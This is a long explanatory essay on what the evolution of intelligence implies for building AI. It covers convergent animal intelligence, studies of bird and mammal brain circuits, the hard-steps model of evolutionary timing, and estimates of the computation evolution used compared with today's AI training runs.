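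- **Corvids (crows and ravens).** Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive other crows to protect hidden food. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.
- **Elephants.** Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognize themselves in a mirror. One review ranks them with the nonhuman great apes.

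The birds are especially striking because their brains are so small. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, corvids and parrots have brains weighing 1 to 25 grams, yet perform about as well on cognitive tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams.

### A small worked example

Shulman lists three ways to explain clever octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The animals' common ancestor may have had a lucky brain design that was easy to extend. Or evolution may have needed extraordinary luck later, to get from the abilities of such animals to those of humans. The animals are evidence only against a fourth possibility, that animal intelligence itself was the extremely hard part.

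All the numbers in this table are invented. The middle column gives the chance that people on a planet with a civilization would find an animal that behaves cleverly, such as an octopus, on a distant branch of their evolutionary tree.

| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Belief before | Chance of finding such an animal | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals | 20% | 1% | 0.3% |
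| Producing the common ancestor's brain design | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Getting from clever animals to humans | 20% | 90% | 25% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the total of these products for all four rows. For the top row, 0.40 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the total is 0.722, so the result is about 50%.

The discovery nearly rules out one way in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but this lowers the overall chance that it was hard in some way only from 60% to 50%. Clever octopuses are just as likely under the other two kinds of luck as they are if intelligence evolves easily. Adding crows and elephants to the calculation wouldn't help much, because they would lower the 0.3% further without helping us choose among the other three rows.

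Someone who initially thought that the step to clever animals was the main obstacle would change their mind much more. Shulman argues more generally that the evidence from evolution changes our estimates under SSA, but not by extreme amounts, so the answer still depends on one's initial estimate.

### Did birds and mammals evolve their brain circuits separately?

Crows and chimpanzees could both be clever because they inherited the same brain circuits. In that case, those circuits would have had to evolve only once, which could have been a fluke. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 address this possibility by comparing how the pallium develops in birds and mammals. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and is central to learning and problem solving.

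In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue. In birds, much of it consists of clusters of cells. Yet sensory information takes a similar path in both. One group of neurons receives it from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A second group combines it, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Biologists have argued for decades over whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their last common ancestor, which lived around 320 million years ago, or evolved it separately.

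In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. They reasoned that if two species inherited the same circuit, their embryos should build it in similar ways. To find out when each neuron formed, they injected chick and gecko embryos at different stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked cells had ended up. The timing in mice was already well known.

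The chick brain has two regions that scientists had proposed as counterparts of the neocortex, and neither develops like it. In one, the neurons that receive sensory input form first, whereas in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. This region also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain. The other region grows from the same part as the neocortex, but when a neuron forms there doesn't determine its role in the circuit. In the mouse neocortex, a neuron's role is closely linked to when it forms.

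In geckos, one circuit develops in an order like the mouse's and another in an order like the chick's. This result is less secure, because it comes from only eight embryos and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

They then measured gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons, all formed early in development. The inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, were similar in the two species. The excitatory neurons, which activate others and form the main path of the circuit, were mostly different. When the researchers sorted cells from both animals into groups by gene activity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while none of the four inhibitory groups did.

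Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals probably evolved these circuits separately, with similar results. Their mathematical model suggests that similar functional demands shaped both. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

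The other two papers partly agree. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with the other animals, while most excitatory types outside the hippocampal regions have diverged. But some bird neurons resembled cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to study enhancers, stretches of DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. It reports that birds and mammals have closely similar inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal brain cells.

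Biologists have since usually summarized the broad pattern as shared inhibitory neurons and divergent excitatory ones, as in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a later paper on bird vision. But according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, they still disagree about which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates.

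These findings make it less likely that the arrangement of the neocortex was a unique stroke of luck. Evolution seems to have reached a similar circuit by at least two routes, though both started with some of the same parts, including the inhibitory neurons.

The three papers also studied chickens rather than crows, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues looked at circuits for the senses rather than for problem solving. The focus on the senses matters because the cortex-like layers and columns found in bird brains occur only in the sensory areas, as *Conscious birds* explains. For higher abilities, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately: large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those areas, and patterns of activity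 that support working memory.

### Luck that all these animals share

Octopuses, crows and elephants are evidence only about what evolved after their lineages split from ours. Anything they inherited from a common ancestor could still have been a fluke. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons might have been extraordinarily hard to evolve.

The lucky feature might also be much less visible than a neuron. Eyes, a favorite example of convergence, have evolved in many lineages with very different anatomies. But they all use proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control eye development, such as PAX6. Their common ancestor already had these proteins and genes. Similarly, some obscure genetic or chemical feature of cells may have made large brains possible in every lineage that has them.

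One reply is that many early strokes of luck wouldn't matter to engineers. Earth's geology and position in the solar system may have been unusually favorable, but engineers don't have to reproduce them to build a computer, and they don't have to invent multicellular life. Neurons are more worrying. Computer models predict the behavior of single neurons impressively well, which suggests that we understand the important parts, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models may have subtle flaws that matter.

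A single lucky event could also have affected all the lineages after they split. Old data on fossil brains seem to show that brain size relative to body size stagnated, or even fell, during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to rise only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Perhaps the dominant animals had prevented more intelligent ones from evolving. If so, the extinction that helped our ancestors may also have allowed crows and elephants to become intelligent, which makes them weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

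Octopuses may be an exception, because they evolved in the sea under different conditions. Soft bodies rarely fossilize, so we may never learn how their brains changed. Even if the extinction was essential, it removed competitors rather than supplying a brain design. The need for an extinction might mean that few planets produce intelligence, without making the problem harder for engineers.

### From clever animals to human-level intelligence

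The brain of an octopus or a crow might also work in a way that can't grow into human-level intelligence, however general the animal's behavior looks. Chess programs, for example, can beat any human at chess, but their methods don't extend easily to other tasks. There is no good reply to this objection yet. Shulman and Bostrom advise giving these animals less weight the more one doubts that their abilities could scale up.

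Only one lineage on Earth has reached human-level intelligence. We might expect more if the last step was easy, unless the first species to take it stopped others from following, as humans may have done. We have driven many species to extinction, every other hominid has died out, and we occupy the niche of dominant tool user. If the first intelligent species on a planet usually prevents others from evolving, most civilizations will share their planet with no other intelligent species, even where intelligence evolves easily.

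This explanation works only if the first intelligent species can control its surroundings. A species that can't make tools might not prevent other intelligent species from evolving. Most of the clever animals discussed here can grasp things with a beak, a trunk or arms with suckers, although dolphins may not be able to.

If humans, by evolving first, prevented other species from reaching similar intelligence, that would explain why we see no second case, but it wouldn't show that one would otherwise have appeared. We therefore can't determine by comparing living species whether the step from clever animals to humans was easy or extraordinarily lucky. The date of that step is a separate clue, because it came late in the history of life but well before the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable.

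## What the timing of evolution says about improbable steps

Humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support complex life. Oceans had formed by about 4.4 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot in roughly 1.1 billion years. By these estimates, the habitable period lasts 5.5 billion years, and 80% of it passed before a scientific civilization evolved.

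In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing would be a strange coincidence unless intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any one planet. The pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear burning. Carter saw no reason for such unrelated processes to take similar amounts of time.

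He asked how long evolution would need, on average, to produce a civilization if a planet stayed habitable forever. This expected wait could be:

- **Much shorter than the window.** Civilizations would then usually appear early, and we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- **About as long as the window.** This would fit the dates, but only by coincidence. For all anyone knew, the expected wait could have been a million years or a trillion.
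- **Much longer than the window.** Most planets would then run out of time. On the few that succeeded, civilization would have to appear before the window closed, and would probably appear fairly late, because a very quick success takes even more luck.

Carter concluded that the expected wait for intelligence to evolve is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. His argument assumes that we don't know how fast intelligence should evolve and that nothing would have held evolution back for billions of years. He found it hard to think of anything that would have.

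### Picking locks in an hour

The argument becomes more precise if intelligence depends on a series of steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. In the simplest hard-steps model, the steps happen in order, and each has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous step is complete.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, compares this to picking locks. Each person has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the people who open all five.

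In these successful attempts, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times. The 1-hour lock takes about 12 minutes on average, and the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, which leaves about 14 minutes. If we replaced the 100-hour lock with one that normally takes a million years, far fewer people would succeed, but those who did would still open it in about 14 minutes.

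So opening a lock quickly doesn't show that it was easy. Hanson applies this to the origin of life, which many people assume was easy because it happened early in Earth's history.

### The formula

Suppose a hard step has a small chance λ of happening in any given year. The chance that it has happened by year t is then about λt. For n such steps, the chance that all of them have happened by year t is proportional to t^n, and the chance that they have all happened by the end of the window, T, is proportional to T^n. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a planet which succeeded within the window had already finished by time t:

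(t/T)^n

The values of λ cancel out in the division. We can therefore learn something from the dates about the number of hard steps, but nothing about how hard each one was.

The expected time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). The steps are like n points scattered at random along the window. They cut it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the last piece is the time left over.

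Cancer follows a similar rule, because a cell usually needs several unlikely mutations to become cancerous. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), it typically needs six or seven, and the timing of human cancers fits the power law. With six mutations, doubling a person's age multiplies the chance of cancer by 2^6, or 64.

For Earth, T is 5.5 billion years and t is 4.4 billion, so t/T is 0.8.

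| Hard steps | Expected time left over (billion years) | Chance of finishing within 4.4 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |

If evolution required four improbable steps, we would expect it to finish them with exactly the 1.1 billion years that Earth has left. Seven steps would also be unsurprising, since 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. A hundred steps would be almost impossible to reconcile with the dates, because they would nearly always have taken until just before the window closed.

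These results depend on when the window closes. In 1983 Carter thought that Earth might stay habitable for about as long again as it already had, so he allowed only one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened the window. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that one later researcher found a best fit of four steps and another found that up to twelve were still plausible. Carter himself raised his estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The estimates are still changing. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which at least plant ecosystems on land die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. With 1.9 billion years left, the best fit would be two or three steps,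 and the figure for seven would fall from 21% to 8%.

Carter was surprised by his low count of hard steps. He had expected several tens, because the fossil record seems to show an important advance, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. His best guess was that most of these advances weren't needed for civilization. Other paths could have led there, perhaps among animals that lay eggs.

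### Where the difficulty for engineers could lie

Shulman and Bostrom use the model to narrow down which parts of our evolution might be hard for AI developers to match. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, which is 0.14% of 4.4 billion years. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened. The other six would then have fallen at random times over the 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the last six million is about 6 × 0.14%, or 0.8%. It is therefore very unlikely that two hard steps have happened since the split.

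One hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is possible, but only if the step could have happened much earlier. Even on planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps usually take hundreds of millions of years. If many kinds of clever animal could have taken the last step over a long period, it isn't surprising that one of them did so recently. But if the step became possible only with apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, it took at most six million years, which would be about as unlikely as two hard steps since the split.

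Many of the proposed hard steps also have little to do with AI. Mills and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that the most common candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells (eukaryotes), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers don't have to repeat the first three. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare even if the parts of its evolution that matter to engineers were easy.

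However, we can't infer from the model that those parts were easy. If one hard step did involve the design of brains, the dates would look the same whether its expected wait was ten billion years or 10^100 years.

Carter also roughly estimated how fast evolution could make changes that don't need such luck. In a large population, even an advantage of about 1% could bring about major changes within a few thousand generations. He concluded that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce us than it would have under strong selection aimed steadily at that result. Engineers can aim a search in this way. But the estimate assumes that useful mutations are always available, and at a hard step they may not be.

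### Luck that leaves no trace in the dates

Some kinds of luck don't affect the timing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but that most early designs can never evolve into human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first takes over and keeps better ones from evolving. Only planets that happened to start with a good design would produce civilizations, and they would do so on a normal schedule. Engineers could also get stuck with a poor design, although they can abandon it more easily than evolution can.

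The same is true of any condition that a planet meets or fails only once, such as having a suitable mass when it forms. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* explains that these "try-once" steps add nothing to n, however unlikely they are.

Competition with dead ends can also change when hard steps happen. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that a hard step may happen sooner on successful planets if it has to occur before a faster transition to a dead end. For instance, simpler genetic codes might have arisen more readily than ours but limited how complex life could become.

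In the basic model, a hard step is also permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had benefited from one. Shulman and Bostrom note that the model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

### Estimating how long each transition should take

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose a fixed set of transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each should take on average. Their full list was the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

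They started by assuming they knew almost nothing about these waiting times. For each transition, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from about the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

The prior put 18% of its weight on combinations of waiting times that would give a planet like Earth a chance above 1% of completing all four transitions. After the update, that share fell to between 0.03% and 0.27%, depending on the dates used.

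The dates had such a large effect because they are evidence against short typical waits but not against very long ones. If complex cells took two billion years to appear, a typical wait of ten million years is hard to believe. The typical wait could still be a trillion years, because observers would exist only on the rare planets where the transition happened in time.

For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the longest wait they allowed. In a version with three transitions, they would have had to cap each wait at about 40 billion years to leave even 10% of the weight on combinations of waits that make intelligence more than 10% likely. They consider such a cap unreasonable because the wait could be enormous if a transition needs one exact combination of many genetic changes that are useless individually, as human language may have. But they acknowledge that the dates can't distinguish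 long waits from extremely long ones. Someone who has biological reasons to expect shorter waits can accept their calculation and still reject their conclusion. So can someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their model to red dwarfs, small stars that shine for about a trillion years. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, the extra time would make hard steps far more likely to occur there, and we should expect to find ourselves orbiting one of these stars. Since we don't, they predict that those planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable for life than Earth.

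### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues, a team of Earth scientists and astronomers, proposed in *Science Advances* in February 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. They think Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed evolution, because for most of Earth's history the environment couldn't support humans or several of the life forms that had to come before them.

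Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to build up. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level, and animals roughly 0.1% to 1%. Humans need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere first held that much reliably about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed.

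They also question whether the proposed hard steps look improbable only because each seems to have happened once. Other explanations are possible:

- **Lost evidence.** The ancestors of algae and plants gained photosynthesis by taking in bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing separately, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would probably never have found out.
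- **Competition.** The first organisms to make an advance may fill the available niches and keep others from repeating it.
- **A changed environment.** Life may have needed an oxygen-free world to begin. By filling the air with oxygen, it may have made a second beginning impossible.

Mills and colleagues grant that the five popular candidates fit the hard-steps model fairly well. The candidates are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. But this even spacing is weak support for the model, which predicts equal gaps only on average. With random timing, the longest of about five gaps would often be ten times the shortest. Some researchers have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing the steps.

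### How strong is the alternative?

The case for oxygen is strongest for humans. It is weaker for animals, because by some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in 2021. They assumed that vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. This made shorter waits much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability remained on waits so long that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Much of that probability comes from their initial assumptions, which allowed very long waits, so the test doesn't rule out the environmental explanation.

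Oxygen rose on roughly the same timescale as the Sun's lifetime, and that coincidence still needs explaining. It is milder than Carter's, because oceans, rocks and continents often change over hundreds of millions or billions of years, whereas the expected wait for intelligence could have been almost anything.

The alternative also requires that oxygen was likely to build up. Mills and colleagues argue that this was probably only a matter of time once the right kind of photosynthesis had evolved. If the buildup was a lucky event, the hard step would be geological rather than biological. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

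Several proposed tests could help show whether the evolution of intelligent life depended on "hard steps", meaning very improbable ones. Biologists could look for signs that supposedly unique advances happened more than once. Earth scientists could work out what conditions each advance needed and when Earth first had them. Astronomers could study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on planets that are old enough, and signs of technology should be common on even older ones. If the origin of life was a hard step, even simple signs of life should be rare.

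### What this means for the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary arguments depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If Carter and Snyder-Beattie et al. are right, that premise is false. It might still be true that the improbable steps came early and that evolution from simple nervous systems to human brains was fairly likely. That narrower premise would be enough for engineers who can skip the early steps.

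If Mills and colleagues are right, the original premise is probably true, at least for planets whose environments develop as Earth's did. The billions of years before humans would then greatly overstate how much searching intelligence required, since much of that time passed before the environment had changed enough for intelligence to evolve. Engineers don't have to wait for oxygen, but selection still operated for 400 million years after oxygen reached a level humans can breathe.

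## How much computation evolution used

To compare hundreds of millions of years of selection with the work of a computer, we need to know how many brains were active in that time and how much computation each one did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated this in 2012 to find out whether people could rerun evolution on computers. Cotra made her own estimate, called the evolution anchor, for Bio Anchors in 2020. Both estimates count only what nervous systems did, and leave out bacteria, plants, the rest of each animal's body and the animals' environment.

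### From insects to FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom start with neurons because testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. To score a simulated animal, the program has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts.

Shulman and Bostrom start their count of neurons with insects, which dominate animal life on land. They give each of the 10^19 insects alive 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24. The figure per insect is deliberately high. A honeybee has almost a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply the total by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small sea creatures, which gives 10^25. Humans add little, because all human brains together contained fewer than 10^18 neurons before agriculture.

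The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom also want to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of running time, so the computer has to work 10^9 times faster than life did. The speed it needs is therefore

10^25 neurons × cost per neuron × 10^9

The table shows this calculation for the kinds of neuron model the paper mentions. The last column gives the total, which is the speed multiplied by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

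| Neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOP/s) | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behavior (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

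Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Only the top of this range follows from their inputs. A speed of 10^31 FLOP/s would allow each neuron one operation every 17 minutes, and they describe no model that needs so little computation. The low end should probably be 10^34 FLOP/s.

The corrected arithmetic, which raises the low end by a factor of 1,000, better supports their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, giving 10^31 FLOP/s. That just about reaches their printed low end, but it is a thousand times too slow for the corrected figure of 10^34.

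### Cotra's nematodes

Cotra's estimate needs fewer steps. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), quotes her working in full. Nervous systems first appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the animals, she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she assumes that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Taking the middle of that range gives

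10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra chose nematodes because the smallest animals seem to do about as much computation in total as the largest-brained ones. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the nematodes' 10^25. But there were far fewer people for most of our history, while the number of nematodes has probably stayed about the same. Cotra concludes that our average ancestor was tiny and did very little computation.

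In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gave the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the 10^41 that Cotra calculated. The larger number matches an estimate that Ege Erdil made by a different method, from the energy Earth receives.

At the low end, Shulman and Bostrom's corrected total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP is only three times Cotra's. This agreement supports the estimates less than it seems to, because both calculations reach about 10^25 FLOP/s through rough guesses that could easily have been different. Cotra's uses about 3 × 10^23 worm neurons at some 30 FLOP/s each, based on the 302 neurons of the best-studied nematode, while Shulman and Bostrom's uses 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each.

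The estimated total is ten billion times higher with the most detailed neuron model than with the one that needs the least computation. No other input to either estimate is nearly as uncertain. Even an exact count of every insect on Earth would not settle whether the answer is nearer 10^41 or 10^51, because that depends on how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for intelligence.

### How far away is 10^41?

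xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run with a credible public estimate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known in July 2026. It was already the largest known run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would pass 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so a larger run may exist.

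The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times the computation used to train Grok 4. On Cotra's numbers, the world's nematodes perform as much computation as Grok 4's training every 50 seconds. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt similarly calculate that the worms would match GPT-4's estimated training computation in about two seconds. They find it hard to take the anchor seriously when AI has achieved so much with so little computation. A defender of the anchor could explain the gap by arguing that evolution wasted most of its computation, but that would make the anchor a poor guide to how much engineers need.

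Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Fivefold growth closes a gap of 2 × 10^14 in about 20 years, which would bring a single run to 10^41 FLOP around 2045. With fourfold growth it takes 24 years, and with sixfold growth 18. (Both rates are within Epoch's margin of error.)

This illustrates the size of the gap but isn't a forecast, because growth that fast almost certainly can't last that long. If hardware improved tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, computation would become about a thousand times cheaper in 20 years. Spending on a single run would still have to grow more than a hundred-billion-fold. Even if a run costs only a million dollars today, spending per run would have to reach 10^17 dollars, around a thousand times the world's yearly output.

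There are already reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies may soon own so many of the world's AI chips that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. The largest runs also tie up chips for months and can require several data centers to work together. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies have for a time achieved similar improvements more cheaply by doing more with models they had already trained.

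The illustration also keeps the target fixed at 10^41. Cotra expected better methods to halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of about five orders of magnitude, which would lower it to roughly 10^36 by 2100. Having enough chips also doesn't guarantee that the run would finish in a reasonable time, because many animals can be simulated in parallel but each generation has to follow the one before it.

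### The cost of a world

Sempere's main objection is that neurons respond to things outside the brain, so a simulation must also include whatever the animals see, eat and run away from. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo needed the state of the board as well as a neural network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world could take more than simulating all the brains in it.

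Simulated environments vary widely in how much computation they need. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s is used only to simulate the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run such programs for all of evolutionary time. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric simulation on an older, slower machine. Both are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. But one game of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 worms, so the calculation greatly understates the computation the environment would need.

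A commenter on Sempere's essay tried a fairer version, which assumed 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment. That is 40% of what Cotra allows for brains and hardly changes the total. Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square meters, so each 10-by-10-meter plot would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough for very detailed physics.

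The same budget gives each worm only a few thousand FLOP/s when divided among the animals. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, the power of a weak graphics card, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered so much and preferred to allow for ten billion human-sized animals, for which the original budget would be more than enough.

Sempere replied that the plots wouldn't be independent, since things move from one to another and the world has to stay consistent. Another reader pointed out that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, such as through their immune systems. A simulation that counts only neurons would have to include those processes in the environment. People usually picture the environment as physics and scenery, so they may underestimate how much computation it needs.

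Cotra considered this problem in her report. Game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and she expected the programs' share of the total to grow as they got larger. Some readers added that text and images can serve as an environment that nobody has to simulate. That is true for language models, but a fixed collection of text can't respond to what a learner does, as the surroundings of all our animal ancestors did.

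The computation needed to simulate evolution has no obvious upper limit if we insist on realism. The blogger Meandering Moose argued that a safe upper bound should cover every molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10^10 people, times 10^28 atoms each, times a million for other life and the surroundings, times 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, this comes to 10^60 FLOP, and they think each atom would actually require much more. Shulman and Bostrom consider such accuracy unnecessary, and they are probably right. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could still evolve, and gave up. They noted that an estimate for such a world would depend on guesses about what evolution could have done without, so it would no longer be based on what evolution did.

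### Starting from sunlight

Erdil's method treats Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply, so it doesn't require counting animals. By Landauer's principle, a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat whenever it erases one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At 3 kelvins the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for roughly 10^47 erasures each year.

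Erdil then lowers this figure for several reasons, which Ahuja and Schmidt list:

- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, so each erasure costs a hundred times as much (two orders of magnitude).
- A single FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three).
- Real systems use much more energy than the minimum (four to five).
- Most of Earth's energy does no work for evolution (two to three).

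He estimates 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Adding up the low and high ends of the adjustments gives a range of 10^43 to 10^46.

Only the correction for temperature is exact. Without the other three, the limit is 10^54 erasures, a physical ceiling for ordinary computation but far too high to be informative. The figure of 10^45 depends on those three corrections, so it is also an estimate, although it allows for 10,000 times more computation than Cotra's.

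Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this ceiling by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body. Most sunlight never powers thinking, so an average joule of sunlight should produce less computation than a joule used by a person. They report ceilings of 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain's energy use and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's, both a little below Cotra's estimate.

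These ceilings appear to be much too low. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the ceiling should be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published one. Ahuja and Schmidt may have counted one year of sunlight instead of a billion, since their ceiling for Landauer's method, 6 × 10^46, is close to Erdil's number of erasures for a single year. They published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully checked. With the billion years included, their method is compatible with Cotra's estimate but doesn't improve on it.

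An energy limit also applies only to the computation that nature performed. A digital copy could need more, because it has to calculate the physical processes that simply happen in a cell. Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron model would take 3 × 10^51 FLOP, about three million times Erdil's figure for all the computation evolution performed.

### Paying for the failures

All these estimates describe a planet where evolution succeeded. If only a fraction f of similar planets succeed, rerunning evolution until it succeeds would take 1/f attempts on average. If each attempt takes C FLOP, the expected total is C/f. For C = 10^41, a success rate of one in a thousand raises the total to 10^44 FLOP. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, where one planet in 10^1000 succeeds, the total is 10^1041 FLOP.

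The right f covers only the part of evolution that engineers would repeat, so a fluke at the origin of life wouldn't lower it.

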